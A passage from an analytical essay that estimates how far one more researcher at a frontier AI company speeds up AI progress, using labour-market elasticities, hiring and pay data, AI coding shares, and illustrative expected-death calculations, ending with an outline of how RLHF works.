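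The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied a case closer to research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30 per cent of them to the United States. According to *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the émigrés were competing for a relatively fixed number of research jobs. Americans in the same fields moved to worse institutions or stopped publishing early, and the total output of mathematicians at American institutions did not rise substantially.

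This is about the strongest evidence there is for replaceability, but it may not carry over to AI companies, because an expanding company can create posts more easily than a mathematics department can. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, quotes a review by David Card and Giovanni Peri, who call top academic posts and journals "natural places to look for strong displacement effects" because their numbers are so rigid.

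The effect also depends on what the researcher would do otherwise, because the formula assumes that she comes from outside the market. If she would otherwise join a rival developer, taking this job changes which frontier developer she helps but adds nobody to their combined workforce, whatever the elasticities are. If she would otherwise stay at her university and publish methods that the developers use, she would contribute to acceleration there too, so only the additional acceleration counts. She adds the full fraction of a researcher given by the formula only if her alternative does nothing to advance frontier AI.

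### Differences in quality and fixed budgets

The formula counts people and ignores differences in quality. If r is 0.75 and the researcher contributes ten days, but each person she displaces would have contributed only seven, she adds 10 − 0.75 × 7, or 4.75 days, instead of 2.5. Todd considered the extreme case in his calculation for doctors. If the health service drops only its worst doctors, and they achieve nothing, a newcomer's whole contribution is extra, whatever the elasticities.

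But the people displaced are not always the weakest. Higher hiring standards exclude people who would only just have met the old ones, while lower pay drives out those with the best offers elsewhere, who may be very good. If each displaced person would have been worth 12 days, the researcher adds only one day. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether AI companies adjust mainly by raising standards or by lowering pay.

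The effect also depends on whether a company's budget fixes its total spending on salaries or its headcount. ε_d is 1 if the total is fixed, as in the example of the health service, and zero if headcount is fixed. With a fixed headcount, one more applicant adds no researchers, however far salaries fall. In the short run, a single team's headcount may be roughly fixed even at a company that is growing fast.

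Computing power could be the tightest limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute researchers for computing power, and gets opposite answers from two models. When it measures the total amount of computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so either can readily replace the other. When it measures computing power by the number of frontier-scale experiments, the estimate is about −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which would mean researchers are of little use without more experiments to run.

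If the second model is right, a new researcher without new chips has to use computing time that her colleagues would have spent on other experiments. Much of her contribution would then be replaceable even if the company would otherwise have left her post empty. This is a better argument for a high r than the existence of a runner-up, but it applies only to work that needs scarce computing power. If she finds a way to get the same result from fewer experiments, a shortage of computing power makes her harder to replace.

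## The labour market for frontier AI researchers

To apply the elasticity formula to AI research, we need to know how much the supply of researchers changes with pay, and how many more researchers companies would hire if pay fell. Data on pay, hiring and turnover give some indication of both. The estimates are very different for the few people who can lead the training of a large model than for other researchers.

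### Pay at the top

In July 2025, news reports said that Meta was offering leading AI researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a commentary on AI pay, recounts the argument that followed. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real and quite cheap compared with the value a company creates. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure lumped together different kinds of pay.

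Other pay figures are just as uncertain. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, repeats press reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but warns that some of the numbers are inflated. 钟 also reports that senior researchers at Google DeepMind generally earn between $500,000 and $2 million a year.

Pay in China is distributed similarly. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a handful of people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), another 10 to 20 at each large company earn more than 10 million, and ordinary researchers earn two or three million. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives a much lower maximum of 20 million yuan.

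A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Higher pay can't quickly produce more of them, because learning to run ten thousand chips requires access to that many, and only a few companies have them. The short-run elasticity of supply for this group must therefore be close to zero, which makes r low.

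High pay is also evidence that a researcher is much better than her best available substitute. Suppose she would save a company $50 million a year in computing costs, and the substitute would save it $10 million. The company should be willing to pay her up to $40 million a year more than the substitute. If the two were equally good, it would have no reason to pay her more.

But some of the premium may be unrelated to how much research gets done. 宁 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the person. If her joining a rival would cost the company another $20 million in lost business, it should be willing to pay a premium of $60 million, even though she would save no more computing power than before. 宁 adds that the premium goes to whatever is currently the tightest bottleneck, and will move when the bottleneck does. So very high pay suggests that r is currently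 low for a few people, but progress depends on them less than their pay implies.

Salaries are also small next to what these companies spend on hardware. By one estimate, the four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026. A one per cent fall in pay gives such an employer little reason to create posts, and if demand responds little to pay, r is higher. This matters less at the very top, where a company may already be hiring everyone it can find who is good enough. If so, one more such person would add one full researcher to the total.

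### Moves between companies

Much of the news about AI hiring concerns people already in the field. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab on 27 July 2026, citing exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be leading research on self-improving AI at OpenAI. In June, Google lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, to OpenAI.

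钟 reports that about 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta within a year. He also cites an estimate by the data firm SignalFire that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. These figures show which employers researchers prefer, but are of little use for estimating r for the industry, because a move from one frontier developer to another leaves the total number of researchers unchanged.

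Such moves can still speed up AI. 智能涌现 describes companies as buying "recipes", meaning what a researcher has learned about mixing data, choosing a model's size and avoiding failed training runs. When Zhou Chang, who had worked on pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024, he helped it make rapid progress on models that handle images and video. Alibaba presumably still knew most of what he knew, so two companies had the recipe instead of one. A university researcher joining her first AI company brings fewer such secrets, but she will learn some and may later take them to a rival.

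Departures also give a rough idea of where displaced researchers go. ChinaTechNews, relaying Chinese press reports, says that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year and that roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, so at least three in seven stayed with a large AI developer. Other senior staff who left China's big technology companies founded specialised start-ups or helped traditional industries use AI. Rejected candidates are probably less likely to find another frontier post, because they have less choice than people who leave for a better offer.

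Whether a runner-up for a research job finds another one depends on vacancies elsewhere. 钟 reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, planned to at least double the size of every department. A runner-up who takes one of those jobs may displace nobody. But a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. A pretraining specialist who isn't hired by any of them has few other places to work.

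### Growth and retention

By 宁's figures, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, while the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150 per cent. Meta's numbers are consistent with a fixed headcount, in which each new hire replaces someone who left. They would also fit a company that wanted to grow but kept losing people.

Anthropic's headcount has grown quickly over several years, which counts against the idea that a newcomer only ever takes someone else's place. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* in late 2023 that its staff had grown from 85 to 300 since January, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, put the number at more than 2,500 by August 2026. But a company can grow quickly and still turn away good people, perhaps because managers can train only so many newcomers at once. In that case, one more applicant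 doesn't make it grow any faster.

Short tenure at Anthropic might look like a sign that people keep leaving. 宁 gives a median of 0.8 years for its researchers, and the investor Paul Kedrosky, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, estimates about nine months for all staff. Growth alone would produce these numbers. If a workforce grows steadily by 150 per cent a year and nobody leaves, the median tenure T satisfies

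2.5^T = 2,

so T is about 0.76 years, or nine months. The figures are therefore compatible with almost perfect retention.

### Queues for ordinary posts

There also appear to be many candidates for jobs below the top level. Fore reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for Anthropic's staff software engineers, a fairly senior grade, and says some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for the interviews. The founder of one coaching company said the expense makes sense if your salary then goes up by $200,000.

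One would expect this if pay were well above the level needed to fill the posts. If a company could attract just enough good engineers, few candidates would need to buy an advantage over the others. The coaching also suggests that many candidates are close to the hiring standard, since a few hours of practice would not help someone far below it. Both points support a high r for engineers. Chughtai's observation that far more people want to join safety teams than the teams can hire supports a high r for safety researchers too.

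Fore also counts more than 500 open roles at Anthropic, including over 60 in AI research and engineering. Open roles alone aren't evidence of a shortage, because any growing company has some. It would be more useful to know how long they stay open and how often people accept offers, since the acceptance rate covers only candidates the company wanted. Even a low acceptance rate is little evidence of how many able people are outside the industry if most of those who decline already work at another frontier developer.

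An investor claimed on a podcast that one new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in stock over four years, according to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026). Even if the claim is true, it shows only that a few graduates get offers like those made to top researchers, not that graduates in general are scarce.

The motives of new recruits also affect r. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that more of them come for the money than for the company's mission. Interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, and one candidate admitted he would not be happy. People who come for money are more likely to leave when pay falls, so if Amodei is right, the supply of researchers is becoming more elastic and r is rising.

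The most sought-after researchers seem to have considerable power over their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that elite researchers are leading a rebellion at their companies. Researchers can rebel much more easily if their employers would struggle to replace them.

### Elasticities for other technical workers

Economists have estimated how the supply of technical workers responds to pay, but for much broader groups than frontier AI researchers. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that the supply of American research workers was quite inelastic. When the government spent more on research, a significant part of the money went into higher salaries for existing researchers. If the supply of AI researchers were similarly inelastic, r would be low, because few people would leave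 when a newcomer pushed pay down slightly.

*Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists in the United States* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) suggests a higher r. It models what would have happened by 2004 if American firms had been unable to hire more foreign computer scientists than they could in 1994. Pay would have been 2.8 to 3.8 per cent higher, and 7.0 to 13.6 per cent more Americans would have worked as computer scientists. Total employment in the occupation would have been 3.8 to 9.0 per cent lower.

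Dividing the changes in employment by the change in pay gives rough elasticities. The elasticity is between 1.8 and 4.9 for the supply of American workers and between 1.0 and 3.2 for demand, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. These elasticities imply that r is between about 0.4 and 0.8. They come from a calibrated model, so they partly reflect its assumptions.

The two results may differ partly because they cover different time spans. Bound and colleagues allow a decade for students to choose computer science and for people in other technical jobs to switch. Over a year or two, supply consists mostly of people who already have the skills. For someone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come within a few years, the short run matters most, so they should expect a lower r than the decade-long figures suggest.

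The evidence from visa lotteries falls in between. Mahajan and colleagues found that a firm that won the right to hire one more skilled foreigner ended up with about 0.4 more graduates, which suggests an r of 0.6 within the firm. But none of these studies covers people who train frontier models. Firms can recruit ordinary computer scientists from a wide range of technical jobs, whereas almost everyone who has led a large training run learned how at one of a few companies.

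### Estimates by type of role

The table applies the formula to guesses at the elasticities that seem consistent with this evidence. They apply to someone who would otherwise do nothing to advance frontier AI and is about as good as the people she displaces.

| Role | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher who can lead large training runs | 0.2–1 | 1–2 | 0.1–0.5 |
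| Engineer | 1–4 | 1–2 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Safety researcher | 1–3 | 0.3–1 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Operations | 5–10 | 0.5–1 | 0.8–0.95 |

Senior researchers have a low r mainly because few people have the experience needed. Engineers can move in and out of the wider software industry, so their supply is more elastic. The number of applicants for engineering jobs suggests an r in the upper half of the range, but the companies' rapid growth suggests the lower half.

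Demand elasticity is low for safety researchers because a company probably sets the size of its safety team by policy and would not expand it much if salaries fell. Many of the people who don't get these jobs would work outside the companies, which also supports a fairly high r. A well-known safety researcher whose skills capabilities teams also want belongs closer to the first row.

A company can hire operations staff, such as recruiters and accountants, from almost any industry, and it needs only a limited number of them. Operations is the only role in the table for which r is reliably close to 1.

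If the safety researcher's work would by itself bring some capability forward by ten days, the range in the table means she actually brings it forward by one to five days. She can therefore discount at least half of the acceleration, but she has no good reason to treat the rest as zero.

### Future supply

Fewer students in the United States are enrolling in computer science degrees, but this will hardly affect hiring at frontier developers for some time. A student who started a degree in 2026 will typically finish in 2030, and a doctorate takes longer. The students who chose other subjects may also have been less interested in computer science than those who enrolled, in which case the number of potential frontier researchers has fallen by less than enrolment.

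The supply of programmers can shrink and still be elastic. Some students may be turning away from programming because they expect AI to take the entry-level jobs. If many of them choose a degree by its job prospects, the long-run supply is quite elastic, and higher pay could bring a lot of them back. That would support a high r for engineers in the 2030s, but it wouldn't help a company that needs to hire someone next month.

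The supply of senior people could also shrink because companies that stop hiring beginners stop training the people who would have become senior later. 钟 cites a count by *The Atlantic* of more than 80 professors who left American universities over several years for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, and points out that they also trained the next generation of researchers. Each move adds to the companies' research now but somewhat reduces the number of researchers later.

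### When AI fills the gap

When a company fails to hire a researcher, the replacement so far has been another person, but increasingly the company can give some of the work to AI agents instead.

The share of Anthropic's merged code written by its model Claude rose from single digits in February 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, the company said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of code contributions in September and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that the filing does not explain what counts as a contribution. The increase in code also does not imply an equal increase in research.

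Anthropic's figures for research as a whole are lower. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised this work, according to Anthropic's post, although ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) describes it as work that Claude does by itself. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude took part in more than 90 per cent of the work, so it was helping someone else with most tasks.

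A company can still need people to guide its work even if they write very little code. Notimerica's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that humans were still directing the development of Anthropic's models, although Claude wrote nearly all the code.

For routine programming, though, r is now close to 1 at Anthropic, regardless of the applicant pool. An AI agent can also start immediately, whereas a runner-up might take four months to arrive. The replacement is not quite complete, because agents use computing power that the company could have used for experiments.

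The elasticity formula can mislead here because it counts only people. If AI is a close substitute for engineers, demand for engineers becomes very elastic, because companies respond to a slight fall in engineers' pay by using more engineers and fewer agents. The formula would then give an r near zero, since a newcomer adds almost a whole job. But she would mostly be doing work that agents would have done, so the amount of research would hardly change. For tasks that AI can do, r therefore has to measure the work that gets done rather than the number of people employed.

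As AI takes over parts of research, the parts it cannot yet do become more important. Suppose a project takes one researcher ten weeks: one to choose the experiment, seven to write the code and two to check the results. If AI writes the code almost instantly, each project takes her about three weeks, so she can complete more than three in ten weeks. If she leaves and nobody else can choose experiments and check results as well as she does, the company loses three projects in that time instead of one.

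There are signs that companies are reaching this point. Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind two of Anthropic's main products, says that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). Anthropic warns in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with AI agents (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Good reviewers and people with good research judgement would then be scarcer than programmers and have a lower r.

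This does not necessarily follow. AI makes each person with good judgement more productive, but r also depends on how many other people have good judgement. Engineers who no longer write code may be good at choosing experiments, which would give the company plenty of substitutes.

Human judgement may also be the scarce ingredient for only a short time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. As AI takes over choosing experiments too, r would approach 1 for almost everyone. However, in the amended November filing, Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. Notimerica adds that the company is considering changing its safety policy to keep humans in charge of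 development. Some jobs would then remain for people even if AI could do them, and candidates would again compete with one another.

If the safety researcher stayed at her university, AI agents could write and run most of the code for making the model follow instructions, so she can discount most of the acceleration from that part of her project. They would be less able to replace her judgement about which failures matter and whether a fix has really worked. That judgement is also much of what she would contribute to safety, so the more confident she is that nobody could replace it, the less she can discount the acceleration it causes.

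## How much one more researcher speeds up AI

To calculate how much she would speed up AI after the discount for replacement, the researcher needs an estimate of the speedup before the discount. The ten days in her example was invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Rough estimates for an average researcher are about an hour.

### Ten per cent more people

In a 2023 online debate about whether safety researchers should avoid work that also makes AI more capable, Christiano said he thought 10 per cent more people doing capabilities work would probably speed up progress by only about 3 per cent. If 10 per cent of all researchers worked on safety, and none of them worried about side effects on capabilities, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. He called this a "rough a priori argument" and told people to look at the facts of each case. He made it before AI systems were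 writing most of the companies' code.

Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to L^β, where L is the number of researchers. If β were 1, 10 per cent more researchers would mean 10 per cent faster progress. Christiano's figure for capabilities work implies that they would mean 3 per cent faster progress, so 1.1^β = 1.03 and β is about 0.3.

One of his reasons was crowding. As more people work on a problem, they duplicate more of each other's work and spend more time coordinating. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed this in 2025 while estimating how fast a company would move if AI did all its research. Economists often represent crowding by an exponent below 1, and Greenblatt used 0.4, which was about the lowest value he had heard of. With that exponent, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to the original workers thinking about five times as fast, and having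 10 per cent more workers is equivalent to a 4 per cent increase in speed. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

Christiano's second reason was that progress depends heavily on computing power, which a new researcher doesn't bring with her. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) supports him. It reports March 2024 interviews in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but its computing power for experiments and training would grow only at the usual rate. The researchers guessed progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time needed to run experiments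 as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

If 900^β is between 2 and 20, β is between 0.10 and 0.44, a range that includes Christiano's 0.3. But a 900-fold increase is a poor guide to the effect of one more person. Computing power would limit progress much more after such a large increase, so the first extra researcher probably adds more than these values suggest. On the other hand, part of the increase came from faster thinking, which doesn't cause crowding as extra people do. The interviewers found all five researchers through their professional networks, and expected the researchers' views to be most typical of people who think AI will advance quickly.

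Christiano's last reason was that safety researchers aren't trying to speed up AI. He thought their work still speeds it up somewhat, since more reliable models are more valuable products. The figure of under 1 per cent is an average over all safety work, including work with almost no commercial use. A project to make the next model follow instructions probably speeds up AI by much more than that average.

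Limited computing power may also slow such a project less than most. Much of the work of making a model follow instructions is fine-tuning, in which a developer gives a trained model a comparatively small amount of further training. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed said that talent limits fine-tuning more than computing power does.

### Algorithms and computing power

Evidence from 2026 suggests a larger role for researchers' ideas in recent progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

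Researchers find the algorithms, but that doesn't show that β is much higher than 0.3. A company uses computing power both to train its final models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan's point about algorithms concerns the first use, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of a company's progress could therefore come from algorithms even if another researcher would add little because they had to wait for chips.

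It is also hard to separate a researcher's contribution from that of computing power. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements work better the more computing power a company uses for training. In his invented example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a researcher finds the design and her company then pays for the larger run, neither of them produced the fourfold gain alone.

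Kaplan's data make the side effects of safety work look somewhat larger. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Radar Digital uses this to illustrate how much reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, can add. Developers use that stage to teach models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. If safety researchers improve reinforcement learning for the second purpose, their colleagues may be able to use the same methods for the first.

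The best evidence against strong crowding comes from adding AI workers. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If so much extra AI labour really doubled the pace, extra research labour still adds a good deal to progress.

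But the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

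Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With computing power fixed, 10 per cent more labour speeds up software progress by 5.4 per cent. The effect on overall AI progress is smaller, because some of that progress comes from larger training runs and more data. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to algorithms. Combined with Greenblatt's formula, this gives a β of 0.33 to 0.44 for overall progress.

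*My picture of the present in AI* also gives a more direct estimate. If AI tools make engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one input. That implies a β of 0.30 to 0.39. Christiano's rough figure is therefore fairly consistent with these newer numbers, although they are also mostly judgements, and speeding up an engineer is not quite the same as adding one.

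### Forty-seven minutes

The following example turns β into time and then into risk. Every assumption in it is illustrative:

- The field has 10,000 researchers, all equally productive.
- Without the newcomer, the world is three years away from AI that could cause human extinction.
- She works for all three years, and β is 0.3.
- A year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.
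- Eight billion people are alive, and only their deaths count.

One more person makes the field 0.01 per cent larger, which speeds up progress by 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003 per cent. Over three years that saves

0.00003 × 3 years = 0.00009 years,

or about 47 minutes. The extra risk of extinction is 0.00009 × 0.01, which is nine in ten million. Multiplied by eight billion people, it comes to 7,200 expected deaths.

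The 7,200 expected deaths are an average over everything that might happen. Her 47 minutes almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone dies, but there is a very small chance that they cause everyone to die.

If r is 0.5, 3,600 expected deaths remain. Even if r is 0.95, the highest value that seemed plausible for operations staff, 360 remain. The number falls below one only if r is at least about 0.9999, and no evidence about hiring could establish that. So a researcher who accepts these assumptions can't treat her acceleration of AI as negligible just because it is short and someone else would have caused most of it.

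The other estimates of β change the result less than one might expect.

| Estimate | β | Time saved by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, capabilities work | 0.3 | 47 minutes |
| Christiano, safety work | under 0.1 | under 16 minutes |
| Researchers interviewed by Forethought | 0.10–0.44 | 16–69 minutes |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | 0.30–0.39 | 47–61 minutes |
| Formula used by Tadepalli, adjusted for the share of progress due to algorithms | 0.33–0.44 | 52–69 minutes |

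At Christiano's upper limit for safety work, the researcher causes 2,400 expected deaths before any discount and 1,200 if r is 0.5. If dangerous AI were only 18 months away, all the times in the table would halve.

The value of a year's delay is much less certain than β. In Gan's scenario, a month's delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. At that rate, speeding AI up by 47 minutes would cause roughly 170,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone. The number would be zero if delay made no difference to the risk, and the speedup would be a benefit if delay added to the risk. So two people who agree about everything in the table could still disagree completely about how much harm she does.

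### The trade-off between safety and speed

Causing 3,600 expected deaths would be a good reason to refuse most jobs. But the benefits of safety work also look enormous by the same arithmetic, because even a slight change in the risk of extinction affects eight billion people.

Christiano's 2023 comments were partly a reply to the idea that people should judge research by its ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. He compared a project that yields one unit of safety and no capabilities with another that yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities, where a unit of either takes about the same work. The first has a better ratio, but he preferred the second. He suggested judging a project by

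safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. The first project then scores 1 and the second scores 10 − X, so the second is better as long as X is below 9.

To use this rule, the researcher has to measure both effects in the same units, most obviously the risk of extinction. In the example, her 47 minutes add nine in ten million to that risk, so taking the job lowers the overall risk only if her safety work reduces it by more than that.

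Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If crowding affects them as it affects everyone else, one more person makes their research 0.03 per cent more effective. That lowers the risk by another three in a million and saves 24,000 expected lives, compared with the 7,200 expected deaths from acceleration. But if all 1,000 lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the extra person saves 2,400 expected lives, and the job does more harm than good. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out replacement on both sides.

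It is common but inconsistent for a researcher to say that one person is too small a part of the field to affect how fast AI arrives, and also take a safety job at an AI company because one person might help prevent a catastrophe. If she treats a 47-minute speedup as zero, she has to treat a safety benefit of similar size as zero too.

Some safety work could outweigh the acceleration even if its chance of success is tiny. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and move much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities at 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. In the example, about 11,000 additional researchers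 would be needed to speed AI up by a year. If the researcher's work inside a company raised the chance of such a policy by even one in 11,000, the expected delay would cancel out the 47 minutes by which she speeds AI up.

She would find it hard to know whether she had achieved this. Nobody can measure a change of one in 11,000 in the chance that a policy is adopted, and people tend to believe their own work matters at least that much. Her contribution to the next model is easier to see. She should therefore be able to describe how her work would lead to the benefit, for example by giving the company's leaders test results they would not otherwise have had.

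### When the average misleads

Each researcher brings the date forward by 47 minutes if everyone in the field contributes equally. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 researchers account for half of all progress, and that the time each person saves is proportional to their share. Each of the 100 then brings the date forward by about 39 hours and each of the others by about 24 minutes, though the average is still 47 minutes.

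A real candidate has some idea of which group she is in. Someone who has already led large training runs is much more likely to be one of the 100, and her acceleration could be 50 times the average. She probably also has a low r, so she can discount less of that acceleration.

There is some evidence that progress is this uneven. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made a huge difference when it replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018. Developers have always chosen roughly the right training settings, with one exception: until 2022, they misjudged how to divide computing power between larger models and more data.

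A more recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, its index of the best models' capabilities rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of progress, and attributes it to reasoning models. The people who developed reasoning models probably sped up AI far more than an average researcher would.

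The value of ordinary experiments may be just as unequal. One researcher interviewed by Forethought thought it probably follows a power law, with a few experiments worth far more than all the rest. Another suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, and that even badly organised companies already run these.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts less weight on breakthroughs. It describes most progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and between them progress depends mostly on tools and resources. If so, researchers would differ less in how much each speeds up AI, but whoever decides how a company spends its money would have a lot of influence.

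Christiano made a similar point when another commenter argued that people concerned about safety have unusually valuable ideas, citing his early work on human feedback. He replied that nearly all clever ideas, whoever has them, seem irrelevant to progress, and that the field persistently overrates them compared with spending money to train larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner than others might have, especially when OpenAI trained its large language model GPT-3. They did this deliberately, expecting a big advance in capabilities, so it was not a by-product of safety research.

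If a decision like that brought AI forward by one month, it would have the same effect as about 930 average researchers in the example. The one month is a guess, but it suggests that a single choice by a company's leaders could outweigh the side effects of its whole safety team.

Christiano may have underrated how much new ideas contribute to AI progress. Reasoning models have appeared since he wrote, and Kaplan now credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. But many of those algorithms work well only in large training runs, so the decision to pay for such runs is still important.

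He had more sympathy for a narrower objection to companies building larger models sooner in order to study their safety problems. This speeds up AI much more than ordinary safety research does, because the first step is to improve capabilities. It also helps safety less than it seems to, since much of the safety work could wait until larger models exist anyway. The researcher's project on following instructions doesn't require a larger model. But if her team also pressed the company to train one early so that they could study it, that request could speed up AI much more than her own research does.

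## Discoveries that others would have made

Under P2, a researcher can discount how much her idea sped up AI only if she can show that others would have had it about as soon, no matter who held her job.

### Time brought forward

Others would eventually have made almost any useful discovery in AI, so a researcher's effect on progress depends mainly on how much sooner she makes it. If she finds a better training method in January that others would have found in July, she has brought it forward by six months.

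If a researcher discovers a method six months before others would have, she brings powerful AI forward by much less than six months, because progress also depends on other things. If the method makes the field move 2 per cent faster, having it six months earlier saves 2 per cent of six months, or between three and four days.

The same reasoning gives the replaced share, r. If dangerous AI is five years away and nobody else would ever have found the method, the field owes her 60 months of faster progress. If others would have found it after six months, it would have had 54 of those months without her, so r is 54/60, or 0.9. In general,

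r = 1 − (delay until others find it)/(time left until dangerous AI).

If dangerous AI is 18 months away, the same six-month delay gives an r of 0.67. The closer dangerous AI is, the less a researcher can discount a result that others would soon have found.

This measure also answers a dilemma that a commenter put to Christiano about his work on RLHF. The commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it did no good, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. So if others would have done the work anyway, both its good and its harm are smaller, but not zero.

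### How RLHF works

After pretraining, a language model can predict the next word of a text, but if someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. A developer can use RLHF to turn it into an assistant, usually in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This step alone is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning.
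2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

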